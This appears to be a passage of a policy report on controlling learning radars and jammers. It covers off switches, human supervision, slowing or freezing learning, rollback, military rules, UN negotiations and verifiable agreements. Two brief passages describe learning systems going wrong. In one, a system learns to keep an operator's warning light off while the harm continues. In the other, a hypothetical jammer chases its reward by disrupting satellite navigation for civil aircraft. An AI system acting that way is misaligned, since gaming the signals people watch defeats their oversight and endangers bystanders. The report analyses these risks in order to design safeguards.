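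Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. Standby had prevented the system from firing, but there was no safe way to take the system out of standby.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Hawley calls it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

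Patriot followed fixed rules, so its operators at least worked with the same logic every day. For a learning system, planners would need to choose a fallback for each stage of a mission. Going silent might be acceptable on the way to an area, for example, but not once an opponent's missile radar had found the aircraft.

### Off switches

An off switch is the simplest fallback, and it should work even if the learning software doesn't respond. For example, it can cut power to the transmitter instead of sending the software a stop command, which a fault in the software could block.

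The designers also have to decide what the system learns from being switched off. If it records the interruption as a failed transmission, it may learn to avoid whatever made the operator intervene. That could help if the operator reacted to the harmful behaviour itself, but if the operator reacted to a warning light, the system might learn to keep the light off while the harm continued. Leaving interrupted periods out of the learning data removes this incentive.

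Distance is a harder problem. ARI points out that autonomy is most valuable when jamming has cut the link to a human controller, which is also when the human can't intervene. One solution is a timer that stops transmission unless the system regularly receives permission to continue. If permission lasts ten seconds, the system stops within ten seconds of losing contact, but an opponent could then silence it by blocking the link for that long. Extending permission to ten minutes makes this much harder, but also lets a faulty transmitter continue for up to ten minutes after its operator loses contact.

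### Is the human on the loop really in control?

The first argument against relying on a human on the loop is speed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about software that finds and fixes security flaws, argues that when a machine acts in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck and organisations remove it. The person then moves from in the loop to on the loop, and finally out of it. ARI argues that supervision in combat turns into rubber-stamping, and proposes that humans take at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exemptions for urgent defence. Applying such a rule to every radar pulse would make machine-speed adaptation impossible.

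Hawley reaches a similar conclusion from experience. An automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and reliable supervision of a complex system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". One general described supervising such a system as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

But Hawley doesn't want to abandon automation. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed and prevent the system from doing its job. In *Speak Over the Noise*, US Navy officer Posey (2023) makes the same argument about the radio spectrum, which in wartime would be too crowded and change too quickly for a person to follow, and wants operators to learn to trust the algorithms.

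The best argument for keeping a person on the loop is that many serious failures last. A radio that has learned to use weak encryption may go on using it for hours. A jammer may keep driving an opponent's radio onto a frequency that ambulances use. These failures can stay within every limit the monitor checks, but a person may recognise them from information the system doesn't have, such as a phone call from the ambulance service. A person who steps in after ten seconds, or even a minute, could still prevent most of the harm.

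To keep operators involved, Cowen and Williams recommend asking for their consent wherever time allows, instead of expecting them to object when something goes wrong. The operator of a learning radar could approve a change of objective or a new set of frequencies, while the radar chose each pulse itself.

Armed forces can test whether their operators are really in control by inserting faults of different lengths into exercises without warning and recording how many the operators stop in time. Patriot's record suggests that such tests are worthwhile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that when tests of Patriot software updates departed from the script, crews still had incidents like those of 2003.

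## What is gained and lost by slowing, freezing or undoing the learning?

Slowing a system's learning gives operators more time to predict and review its behaviour, but the system takes longer to recover when an opponent finds a weakness. Freezing the learning keeps the strategy as people approved it, while a learning opponent keeps improving against it. The main exception is a strategy that chooses at random with equilibrium probabilities, because the opponent can't gain by learning it. People can also retrain only a small part of the system, set what it learns to expire, or return it to an approved earlier version.

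All five controls are separate from control of individual transmissions. A radar can still change frequency on every pulse while its strategy is frozen. It can also learn without restriction even if a policy reasoner must approve each pulse.

### How much time a lower learning rate buys

Halving the learning rate η should lengthen the predictable period about fourfold, because the limit that Cheung and Piliouras proved for Lyapunov time, the time a tiny gap between two runs takes to double, is of the order of 1/η² rounds. In the two-channel contest between a radar and a jammer, when both are near a 50/50 split between the channels, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the doubling time from 139 rounds to about 555, or from 0.14 to 0.56 seconds at 1,000 rounds a second.

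This assumes that both sides halve their rates. If the radar learns at rate a and the jammer at rate b, a gap doubles in about 1.39/(ab) rounds. If only the radar halves its rate, the gap takes twice as long to double, and the jammer can cancel even that gain by doubling its own rate.

The upper bound on the Lyapunov time scales as 1/η², so lowering the learning rate η raises the longest possible time but doesn't guarantee a minimum. The actual time also depends on the payoffs and on how close each side comes to abandoning an option.

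The proof also requires very slow learning when there are many options. If the radar and the jammer each had 81 options, the number Liu and colleagues gave their simulated radar, the learning rate would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion. At 1,000 pulses a second, the radar would need at least 16 days to change the odds between two options by a factor of 2.7. Using the result to set a practical learning rate for such a radar therefore means extrapolating far beyond the proof.

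Small differences between learning rules can matter too. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three rules that behave almost identically when steps are tiny, using simple congestion games, in which an option gets worse as more players choose it. With large steps, multiplicative weights nearly always became chaotic, while a variant that multiplies each weight by 1 + η × payoff, instead of by an exponential, always converged. That variant would not stop the swings in the two-channel contest from growing, because the two formulas are almost the same near 50/50.

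Another option is to reduce the learning rate as the engagement goes on. If both sides start at 0.1 and divide by the square root of the number of rounds played, swings near 50/50 grow by only about 5 per cent in ten seconds. By then the rate is 0.001, so the radar responds 100 times more slowly than at the start. If the jammer waited until then to change its behaviour, the radar would barely adapt.

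### What slow learning costs

The table shows the effects of different learning rates on the two-channel contest at 1,000 rounds a second. The second column assumes that both sides use the same rate. The third assumes that the radar starts by using one channel 99 per cent of the time and that the jammer then blocks that channel continuously.

| Learning rate | Time for a small gap to double | Time for the radar to cut its use of the blocked channel to 50% | Extra pulses lost to a jammer that predicts the learning |
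|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 14 seconds | 0.23 seconds | 0.25% |

The last column follows from Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. They study an opponent that knows a learner's payoffs and learning rule and plans ahead. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, where the learner uses multiplicative weights and starts with all its m options equally likely, the opponent's total gain over T rounds, beyond what it would get at equilibrium, is at most

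ln(m)/η + ηT/2

The first term is a one-off loss from learning slowly. Suppose a jammer can reach only the first of two frequencies, and the radar starts by using both equally. If each jammed pulse counts as a loss of 1, then at a learning rate of 0.1 the radar loses about 7 pulses before it has abandoned the jammed frequency, and at 0.01 it loses about 70.

The second term is a continuing loss from learning fast. Each update moves the radar's strategy in a direction that the opponent can predict and exploit. At a learning rate of 0.1 in the two-channel contest, a jammer that does this could block 52.5 per cent of pulses instead of 50.

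The best learning rate therefore depends on how long the engagement lasts. With two options, the bound is lowest at a rate of about 0.037 for a one-second engagement and 0.012 for a ten-second one. Someone who sets a limit on the rate before the mission has to guess how long the engagement will last.

The regret guarantee of Liu and colleagues involves the same trade-off. Over ten seconds, the guarantee for their radar is strongest at a learning rate of about 0.021, which keeps average regret below about 0.04 a pulse. If people limited the rate to a tenth of that, the guaranteed limit on average regret would rise to about 0.21 a pulse. The radar might do much better than this in practice, but people would lose most of the assurance the proof offers.

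### What a learning opponent does to a frozen strategy

During a freeze, the system keeps sensing and transmitting but doesn't change its decision rule. Test results for that rule remain accurate, and engineers can take hours or days between missions to replay the logs, retrain the system and compare the new version with the old one. They might notice, for example, that the new version has dropped strong encryption, and ask whether someone was interfering with it.

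The weakness of freezing is that an opponent can adapt quickly to a fixed strategy. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, a radar faced a jammer whose probabilities never changed. The radar's best algorithm needed only about eight pulses, or eight milliseconds, to hold a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio of 3 decibels. The jammer never used one of the three frequencies, so the radar only had to detect that it was clear. Jammers with fixed rules that reacted to the radar's recent pulses took longer to beat, but still only one or two seconds.

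*PyJama* (2024) reports a similar result with the roles reversed. A jammer that spread its power evenly spoiled about 7 per cent of the data blocks sent to a conventional receiver. A jammer that had learned from simulation spoiled up to 90 per cent with the same power. Another receiver defended itself by measuring the jamming during two short silences in the transmission. The jammer learned to stay quiet during them, which made the defence completely ineffective. Both receivers processed signals in a fixed way, so neither could respond.

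Continuing to learn doesn't guarantee safety either. In Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a radio user picked one of 16 channels in each time slot, only two of which were good. Without jamming, the user found a good channel more than 85 per cent of the time, even though it made a tenth of its choices at random to explore. Against a jammer that also learned, the user kept learning, but its success rate was 20 per cent or less about 80 per cent of the time.

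The jammer in that simulation also limited its own learning by not updating its strategy when the user was doing very badly, because copying a failing opponent could have led it to learn the wrong strategy. A well-timed freeze can therefore help a system, even in a contest between two learners.

No study found so far compares how the same radio or radar performs against a learning opponent when its own learning is left on, slowed or frozen. Such a comparison would be the best way to measure how much a freeze reduces performance. Existing results show that fixed strategies can fail quickly, but not how much better the same system would have done if it had kept learning.

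A freeze also delays useful lessons until the next mission, including any about radar modes that an opponent has saved for war. If the opponent destroys the aircraft before it sends back its recordings, those lessons are lost.

### A fixed strategy that can't be exploited

A radar with two identical channels can use each half the time and stop learning, leaving the jammer nothing to exploit. An equilibrium strategy gives a side the same protection in any zero-sum game. Assos and colleagues measure how much an opponent can gain, beyond its equilibrium payoff, when it plays against a side that learns.

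This protection lasts only while the game stays the same. Suppose channel 2 becomes noisy, so that only half its unjammed pulses produce a usable echo. If the radar still uses each channel equally, the jammer can stay on channel 1 and leave the radar with usable echoes from 25 per cent of its pulses. At the new equilibrium, the radar uses channel 1 a third of the time, which guarantees usable echoes from about 33 per cent of its pulses. It should use the worse channel more often because the jammer has more reason to attack the better one.

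If engineers can calculate an equilibrium strategy for each of several expected conditions, they can let the radar switch between those strategies. The radar would then adapt without learning, and people could examine every strategy in advance.

### Retraining only the final stage

Partial retraining is a compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn without restriction. In Haigh's design, a deep neural network, fixed before the mission, turns each incoming signal into a list of features, which the system can combine with traditional measurements chosen by engineers. A much simpler final stage classifies the signal from this information, and only that stage retrains during the mission. It could be the network's last layer or a separate method such as a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes.

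Haigh proposes keeping the deep network fixed and updating only the final layer, mainly for speed, because a deep network can't learn from a single example during a mission. This could also make updates easier to review. If the fixed network produces 128 features and the final layer chooses among ten types of signal, the final layer has only 1,290 adjustable numbers, while the whole network may have millions. For each type of signal, the final layer adds up the features with different weights, so an engineer can see which features an update has made more important.

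Testing also takes less computation. Since the features of a known signal never change, engineers can calculate them once for, say, 10,000 reference signals and store them. Checking a new final layer against them takes about 13 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds. The system could run this check after every update and reject any version that no longer recognises known signals.

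However, a small change can still have large effects. The final layer could learn to label every signal as friendly, and passing the check is weak evidence that it labels signals outside the reference set correctly. The final layer also can't separate two signals if the fixed network gives them the same features, so freezing the network limits what the system can learn about unfamiliar equipment. A system that can learn something useful from one real example may also be misled by one false example.

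### Letting lessons expire

Clancy and Goergen propose that what a radio has learned should expire, so that the radio has to relearn it. This limits how long a false lesson can do harm. In the earlier example of a radio with a fast and a slow mode, an opponent blocked 20 fast transmissions and kept the radio in slow mode for about 2,100 more transmissions. If the radio erased its averages every 500 transmissions, the harm would last at most 500 transmissions after the jamming stopped.

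The opponent could repeat the attack just after a reset, when the radio is easier to mislead because its memory is empty. One blocked transmission would then be enough to make the fast mode look useless. But the opponent would have to keep transmitting, which gives people more chances to detect it.

Expiry can also help a system keep up with an opponent that changes. *Jamming Bandits* (2014) simulated a jammer facing a radio user whose strategy changed over time. The jammer adapted poorly when it learned from its entire history, because old observations could describe a strategy the user had abandoned. It adapted faster when it divided time into shorter periods.

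It is less clear whether expiry makes behaviour more predictable. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies a very large population choosing between two resources, such as two roads, that each get worse as more people use them. Everyone learns by multiplicative weights, but their log-odds shrink by a fraction σ each round, so older results count for less.

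In their example, 40 per cent of people use the first road at equilibrium. With no memory loss, large learning steps produced chaos. With σ at 0.25, chaos began only at much larger steps. With σ at 0.5, the worst outcome was regular alternation between two states, which is predictable but not stable. But with σ at 0.5, large enough steps still produce chaos if the equilibrium share is below a third or above two thirds.

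This result may not transfer to a radar and a jammer. The people on the two roads share a potential function, all follow the same rule and move together, so their behaviour becomes unstable only when they overshoot. A radar and a jammer each adapt to counter the other, and their swings grow even when each step is small. The radar's designers also can't make the jammer forget what it has learned.

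In the two-channel contest, forgetting helps. If a radar with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks its log-odds by 2 per cent each round, the swings near 50/50 shrink by about 27 per cent a cycle, even if the jammer learns at the same rate and forgets nothing. But forgetting pulls the radar towards using both channels equally, which happens to be the equilibrium here. In a contest with a different equilibrium, it would pull the radar away from its best strategy. The radar would also quickly forget useful lessons, since each would lose half its weight in 34 pulses, or about a thirtieth of a second.

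Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about opposed players in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. They studied a broad family of learning rules that don't forget quickly, including the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which calms the two-channel contest. They proved that for every rule in the family and any number of rounds, there is a zero-sum game with only two options per side in which play is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds.

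In these games, one side should choose its first option almost all the time. While that option does well, its accumulated score builds up a large lead over the second option's. When the opponent changes its behaviour and the second option becomes better, the lead takes many rounds to disappear, and play overshoots the equilibrium. A related rule that doesn't build up such a lead converged quickly in the same game.

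This is a good reason to limit how much past success can count, but it doesn't show that a simple expiry date would work. Both sides in the study also used the same learning rule, but an operator can't choose an opponent's learning rule.

### Returning to an approved version

If a system has learned something harmful, operators can restore an earlier version that people have already tested. This works even when nobody understands what went wrong, as long as the restored version predates the harmful learning. The US Navy design described by Goodman and colleagues keeps a reserved set of weights alongside the set that is learning, and a test set to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

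With only two sets, however, a newly approved version overwrites the old one. If operators discover the fault later, they need an archive of earlier versions and logs that show when the behaviour changed. They also have to roll back every part of the system that learned from the same false signals. Resetting a radar's strategy would achieve little if its signal classifier still misidentified the jammer.

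Fully restoring a saved version also erases everything useful the system has learned since. With multiplicative weights at a constant learning rate, engineers who suspect that an opponent manipulated 400 particular pulses can instead subtract those pulses' payoffs from each option's total and keep the rest. Deep networks are much harder to correct this way because each update depends on the ones before it.

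An opponent may even benefit when the system returns to its old strategy. Wang and colleagues simulated a jammer that paused its attacks before the user could settle on a new strategy, so that the user would go back to the old one. The jammer then reloaded its own original strategy, which it had trained against the user's old behaviour, retrained briefly and attacked again. An automatic return after every failure could make this easier, because the system would keep going back to a strategy the opponent had already learned to beat.

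Operators could instead choose among several approved versions. Wang and colleagues propose training two strategies that rarely make the same sequence of channel choices, so that a jammer that has adapted to one is poorly prepared for the other. They warn against doing this simply by having the strategies use different channels, because a jammer could then learn one response that works against both.

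## What do military rules and agreements between opponents add?

Military rules can make a commander accountable for a learning system's objective, the area and time in which it operates, and the effects it may have, but they do much less to control how it learns. American and British policies both cover some electronic attack, but neither forbids learning during a mission. The text that governments are discussing at the United Nations is mainly about weapons that kill. Opponents could also agree on limits, but an agreement helps only if each side can see whether the other is complying, which is feasible for protected frequencies but nearly impossible for learning.

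### Do rules on autonomous weapons cover jammers?

The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition, which Sari (2026) cites, covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic, such as a missile, or non-kinetic, such as a jamming signal. A jammer that selects and engages its own targets can therefore count as an autonomous weapon system. The directive requires that such a system's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

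Jammers have an easier route to approval, though. The directive requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and its 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. It doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, such as most radars, so a learning radar and the learning jammer it faces can come under different rules, even in the same armed force.

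The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is broader because its principles cover all military AI, in radars as well as jammers. One principle calls for continuing reliability checks, particularly as systems learn. The policy doesn't specify how often to check or how much change is too much.

The United Nations text comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the system must be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". A jammer that only blinds a radar probably doesn't fit this description, because blinding a radar doesn't itself kill anyone.

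Other parts of the wording could still cover some electronic equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said shortly before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description also covers any "combination" of weapons and other components that operate together. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change from one engagement to the next. A learning receiver that passes a ship's position to a missile battery might then be part of a lethal autonomous weapon, while the same receiver connected to a jammer might not.

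The text doesn't bind anyone yet. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the wording changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" on the last morning, after Russia refused to give way.

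Existing law still applies in the meantime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence, so it is disputed whether jamming that causes no physical harm is an attack. If it isn't, the detailed rules on attacks don't cover it, but the protocol's duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies because it covers every military operation.

### The disputed clause on machine learning

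Diplomats have tried to address learning during missions. In its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025), the expert group GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that a system couldn't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A month later, Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reported concerns about the word "significantly".

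"Mission parameters" is at least as unclear. If the term means the area, the time and the permitted targets, a jammer can replace its whole strategy without changing any of them, so the clause doesn't restrict learning. If the term includes the strategy, the clause is far too strict, because a fast learner would need a human decision within milliseconds.

By the group's last session, the draft allowed a substantial change to a system if a human had made or authorised it. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, records the objections. Israel's delegate argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits set beforehand, and wanted to rule out only changes that would violate the law of war. China's delegate feared that the clause would require constant human control. The American delegate called the clause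 problematic practically and legally. Belgium thought it was too weak because a manufacturer's employee could approve the change, and wanted to require approval by someone operating the system.

Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters a human had already authorised. This suggests that some form of the clause survived and that it lets a system adapt within limits a person has set. Self-protection is a large exception here because it is a main use of jammers on ships and aircraft.

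The draft also contained a requirement that could matter more for learning systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a ban on using these weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and a paragraph that calls for predictability and traceability. Good logs could make a learning jammer traceable, but its next pulse is unpredictable by design. The jammer could therefore meet such a standard only if "predictable" refers to its effects and something reliable keeps those effects within bounds.

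The American directive requires new tests when a system changes after its operational evaluation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reads this as including changes caused by machine learning. If the rule were applied literally, a jammer that updates its strategy after each of 1,000 pulses a second would need 1,000 rounds of testing a second. The requirement makes sense for learning between missions, but it effectively bans learning during a mission unless the testers approve a range of possible strategies in advance.

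### Approving objectives instead of actions

No commander can approve individual pulses, so "human judgment" has to apply to something larger. Suppose a commander authorises a jammer to protect a convoy from one type of targeting radar. The authorisation covers the area within 40 kilometres of the convoy, from 02:00 to 04:00, and forbids the jammer to use distress frequencies or disrupt navigation at a nearby airport. At 1,000 pulses a second, the jammer makes 7.2 million choices under that one authorisation.

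Several governments accept that people can control a weapon without supervising it in real time. In the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate says that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain's 2022 policy also allows control through operating parameters instead of real-time supervision. Singapore's delegate explains that incoming threats may leave an air defence crew only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate adds that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

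The ICRC's position also partly supports approval in advance. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. On that view, the jammer's commander is in control if the limits actually keep the jammer's effects away from the airport.

Critics reply that a decision may be wrong an hour after it is made. Norway's delegate argued that constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change, and that people must then be able to apply the new judgement to the system. Pakistan's delegate warned that a commander's advance determination could come to replace control. Even a very careful commander may have no means of restraining what the system does next. Sri Lanka's delegate went further and called "indirect" control a legal loophole.

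The critics are right that approval is not the same as control, as the convoy example shows. If a separate component enforces the frequency, area and time limits, they can hold whatever the jammer learns, so the commander controls those. The ban on disrupting the airport is weaker because the jammer can't measure what the airport's receivers pick up. The commander is relying on a forecast, which may rest on tests of a strategy the jammer no longer uses. Someone therefore needs to watch the airport and be able to withdraw the authorisation. Without that, it seems misleading to say that the commander controls the effects, even if the decision at 02:00 was lawful and sensible.

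Some proposed limits also work poorly for jammers. Norway and Nigeria wanted the UN text to restrict the number of engagements a system may carry out by itself. If every jammed pulse counts as an engagement, a jammer would reach a limit of 100 in a tenth of a second, but if the whole two hours counts as one engagement, the limit would have no effect. Limiting total transmission time or total energy would probably work better.

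US Army Cyber Command offers a rare public account of how an armed force decides what to delegate, although it concerns computer networks and not the radio spectrum. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports how the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in October. For now, a human is in the loop for all work by AI agents. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised.

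Approving each task based on observed performance seems a sensible way to extend trust gradually, but it works less well if the agent changes after the board has decided. The command's AI teams check in with their human colleagues daily, while a radar at the simulated rate sends 86.4 million pulses between check-ins. The board's method would therefore suit decisions about which functions a radar may automate, but it couldn't monitor what the radar learns in use.

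### How a contest in the spectrum could escalate

Interference with satellite navigation already affects people outside the contest. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turned back to Helsinki because of it. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport set up an approach that didn't depend on satellites. No public evidence suggests that a learning system was responsible.

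Armed forces have also misread interference. In May 1967, US early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain all appeared to be jammed. Some commanders suspected the Soviet Union and prepared aircraft for launch, until forecasters explained that a solar storm was the cause. Delores Knipp and colleagues reconstructed the episode in a 2016 study. The Patriot unit that destroyed a US Navy F-18 in 2003 had reacted to a false missile track caused by radar interference. Neither case involved mutual learning, but both show that interference can lead people to use force or come close to it.

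Learning could make such mistakes more likely by producing behaviour that nobody ordered. In a hypothetical case, a jammer earns a reward for every radar it disrupts. It learns that jamming a satellite signal disrupts a whole group of radars at once, because they all get their timing from satellites. Civil aircraft in the area lose navigation too. The jammer's owners see its score rising, but to the government across the border the disruption looks like a deliberate attack on air travel.

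Warning systems pose a harder problem, because interference with them is weak evidence of something very serious. Suppose an early-warning radar suffers severe interference on one peacetime day in a hundred, and would certainly suffer it on the day of an attack. If the chance of attack on any given day is one in 10,000, interference raises it to about 1 per cent. A commander who assumes an attack whenever there is interference will be wrong about 99 times in 100, but nobody can ignore a 1 per cent chance of attack. Learning jammers that probe a warning radar to see what works would cause more false alarms, which would make interference even weaker evidence of a real attack.

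Jamming a command link can remove the means to de-escalate. If an uncrewed aircraft loses contact and keeps following its last instructions, its owner can't recall it, and the opponent may take its continued approach as a new decision. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* predicts that autonomous weapons without shared guardrails will probably lead to an escalatory spiral of accidents and miscalculations. This forecast concerns autonomous weapons in general, and the public record contains no example of learning jammers starting such a spiral.

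A good reply to these worries is that electronic effects are often reversible, since most receivers work again as soon as the jamming stops. A state that can jam a radar may not need to bomb it, and leaders face less pressure to retaliate for a lost signal than for a lost crew. Interference with satellite navigation in the Baltic region has gone on for years without leading to armed conflict.

But a reversible signal can have irreversible consequences, such as an aircraft crash or a warning that arrives too late. Reversibility also reassures only an opponent who believes that nothing else will follow the jamming. Air forces commonly jam radars just before they strike, so a defender may have to decide what the jamming means while it is still going on.

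### Would a shared pause help?

Financial markets have paused trading to stop automated systems from reacting to each other in harmful ways. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the two US market regulators traces the fall partly to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

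High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Each program was following its own rule, and no one had chosen the combined result.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was enough partly because other potential buyers could use the pause to notice that prices were too low.

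A radar and a jammer have no one in that role. If both sides in the two-channel contest paused for five seconds and then carried on from their existing strategies, the swings would resume at the same size. Both sides would have to reset their strategies as well, and even then two fast learners could be swinging widely again about half a second later.

The exchange could also impose the pause on everyone, because all trading in that contract took place on its system. American shares traded on many venues at once, and the results were much worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues carried on. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and regulators introduced pauses that applied to a share on every venue.

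Opponents in a conflict share no venue and answer to no common authority, and nobody can cancel what happened before a pause. Each side also has a reason to cheat. For example, a radar that freezes its strategy while it favours one channel is an easy target for a jammer that ignores the pause. One side is usually ahead at any given moment, so it loses by agreeing to stop. An automatic pause during fighting therefore looks unrealistic. Quiet periods agreed in advance, such as during a rescue, are more plausible because neither side has to give up an advantage at short notice.

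### Agreements that each side can check

Rivals have made agreements about interference before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1989 they agreed not to interfere with each other's command and control networks in ways that could cause injury or damage. Both agreements covered peacetime relations between governments that wanted to avoid a war, so they are weaker evidence of what agreements would hold during one.

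| Possible agreement | What an opponent can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming on certain frequencies | Strong signals on those frequencies, and roughly where they come from | Who ordered them, or whether they were a mistake |
| Quiet periods | Whether transmissions stop | Whether systems go on listening and learning |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Whether the other side answers, and how soon | Whether its explanation is true |
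| No in-mission learning | Changes in behaviour | Whether the decision rule changed |

Protected frequencies are the most promising subject for an agreement. Any receiver within range can detect a violation, and several receivers can locate the transmitter by comparing the signal's arrival times. A radio wave travels 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so accurate timing gives a useful position. Neutral states and airlines could also collect evidence. The agreement would have to keep military traffic off these frequencies too, because otherwise a learning opponent has a reason to hide there.

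The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates use of the radio spectrum, already contains a general rule against harmful interference. But it also leaves states free to run their military radio installations, which need only follow the rules on interference as far as possible. A specific list of frequencies, with no military exception, would go further.

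An incident channel would help most when one side misreads the other's intent. It would be too slow to interrupt a contest that shifts several times a second, but a government could use it to say within an hour that it had switched off a faulty jammer. The other side could then check whether the signal had stopped. To make such a report, the government would need to know what its own system had done, which is another reason to keep detailed logs.

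A ban on in-mission learning fails this test almost completely. Outside observers see only a jammer's transmissions, and a fixed rule that takes earlier results into account could produce any series of transmissions that a learning jammer does. Even perfect monitoring therefore can't prove that a jammer learned. Inspectors could examine the software, but few armed forces would show an opponent how their jammers work. The US Air Force's target of updating threat libraries in three hours suggests that an inspected version could also soon be out of date. Opponents could more realistically agree to limit the effects of their systems, with each deciding for itself how much learning is safe within those limits.

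Even agreements that need no verification have lost support. CIGI reports that more than 60 countries signed a voluntary text on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including the United States but not China. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed.

The United States and China have made some progress on their own. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US government had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

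US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. A written version would still have to define what counts as a decision, because a commander who authorises two hours of jamming is "involved" in all 7.2 million pulses. The other side also could not check compliance, since a pulse looks the same whether or not a person approved it.
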